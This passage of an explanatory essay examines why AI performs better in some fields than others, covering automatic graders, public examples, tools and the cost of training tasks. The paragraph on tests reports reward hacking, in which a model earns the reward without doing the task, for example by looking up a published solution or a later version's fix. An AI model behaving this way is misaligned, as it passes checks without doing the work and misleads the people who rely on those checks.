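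This advantage may not apply to every kind of forecast. Governments usually want to know what would happen if they adopted a policy, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on such questions about a year earlier. Experts consulted for the piece thought AI was still behind superforecasters on them.

### The part of software that tests miss

AI's results in persuasion and forecasting suggest that it can reach human level without fast checks, but its results in programming without a clear specification suggest that such checks help. This kind of programming also produces text, uses the same tools as other programming, and is something the same companies want to sell. But it lacks a good automatic grader, and AI does it much less well than it writes specified code.

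A researcher at a small AI laboratory told Barber and Denain that many solutions pass the tests, but some reflect better engineering choices than others, and the grader can't detect the difference. Training on tests alone can also teach a model to earn the reward without doing the task. Interviewees named this problem, called reward hacking, as their main worry. For example, a model may look up a published solution or find the fix in a later version of the same project.

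Some of the lag comes from missing information. An agent can't guess a customer's unstated needs from the code, and a better grader would not supply them. But other failures, such as the lapses in thoroughness that FrontierCode penalises, happen when the agent has everything it needs. The difficulty of checking the work explains these failures better than missing information does.

Persuasion probably didn't have this problem because a conversation lasts only a few turns and a weak reply does little harm, whereas a large program depends on hundreds of decisions that affect one another. Text written by people may be enough to teach a model to do a short task well, but long tasks require it to notice and fix its own mistakes, which it learns best from feedback showing that it has made one. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

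The tests may also exaggerate programming's lead. Automatically graded benchmarks resemble AI training more closely than ordinary work does, so they probably overstate AI's ability most in the fields where companies concentrate their training.

### How long each advantage could last

The explanations make different predictions about the fields that are behind.

| Source of the advantage | What would reduce it | Fields that should catch up late |
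|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks | Reliable graders for other work | Those with slow or disputed results, such as management and psychotherapy |
| Public examples | Access to private records, or better learning from few examples | Those that depend on unwritten or confidential knowledge |
| Text and direct tools | Better vision and control, or software that agents can operate through code | Nursing, repairs and other physical work |
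| Companies' effort | Larger markets outside coding | Small or poorly paid occupations |

Companies' effort looks like the most temporary of these reasons. Training tasks usually cost between $200 and $2,000 each, so 10,000 tasks in a new profession would cost $2 million to $20 million. Barber and Denain quote an estimate of $2,400 in computing power per task, which would add $24 million for training. A company willing to spend $1 billion could do this for many professions. Companies are already doing it for office work, and better coding agents may help by building the replicas of office software.

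Paying for a grader is easier than making sure it grades correctly. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that finding experts was less of a problem than managing them and checking the quality of their work. A company can compare a finished accounting spreadsheet with a reference solution, but none exists for a manager's decision to reorganise a department. The result of that decision also depends on many later events.

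Vision and control are also improving, so computer use should lag by years at most if companies keep working on it. Physical work could take much longer, especially if its horizons keep growing as slowly as Tesla's did.

In medicine, AI would improve at diagnosis sooner than at choosing treatments. It could practise diagnosis on old cases with known outcomes, much as forecasting systems practise on old questions. But old records show only what happened under the treatment the patient received. To learn whether a different treatment would have worked better, someone has to try it and wait for the results.
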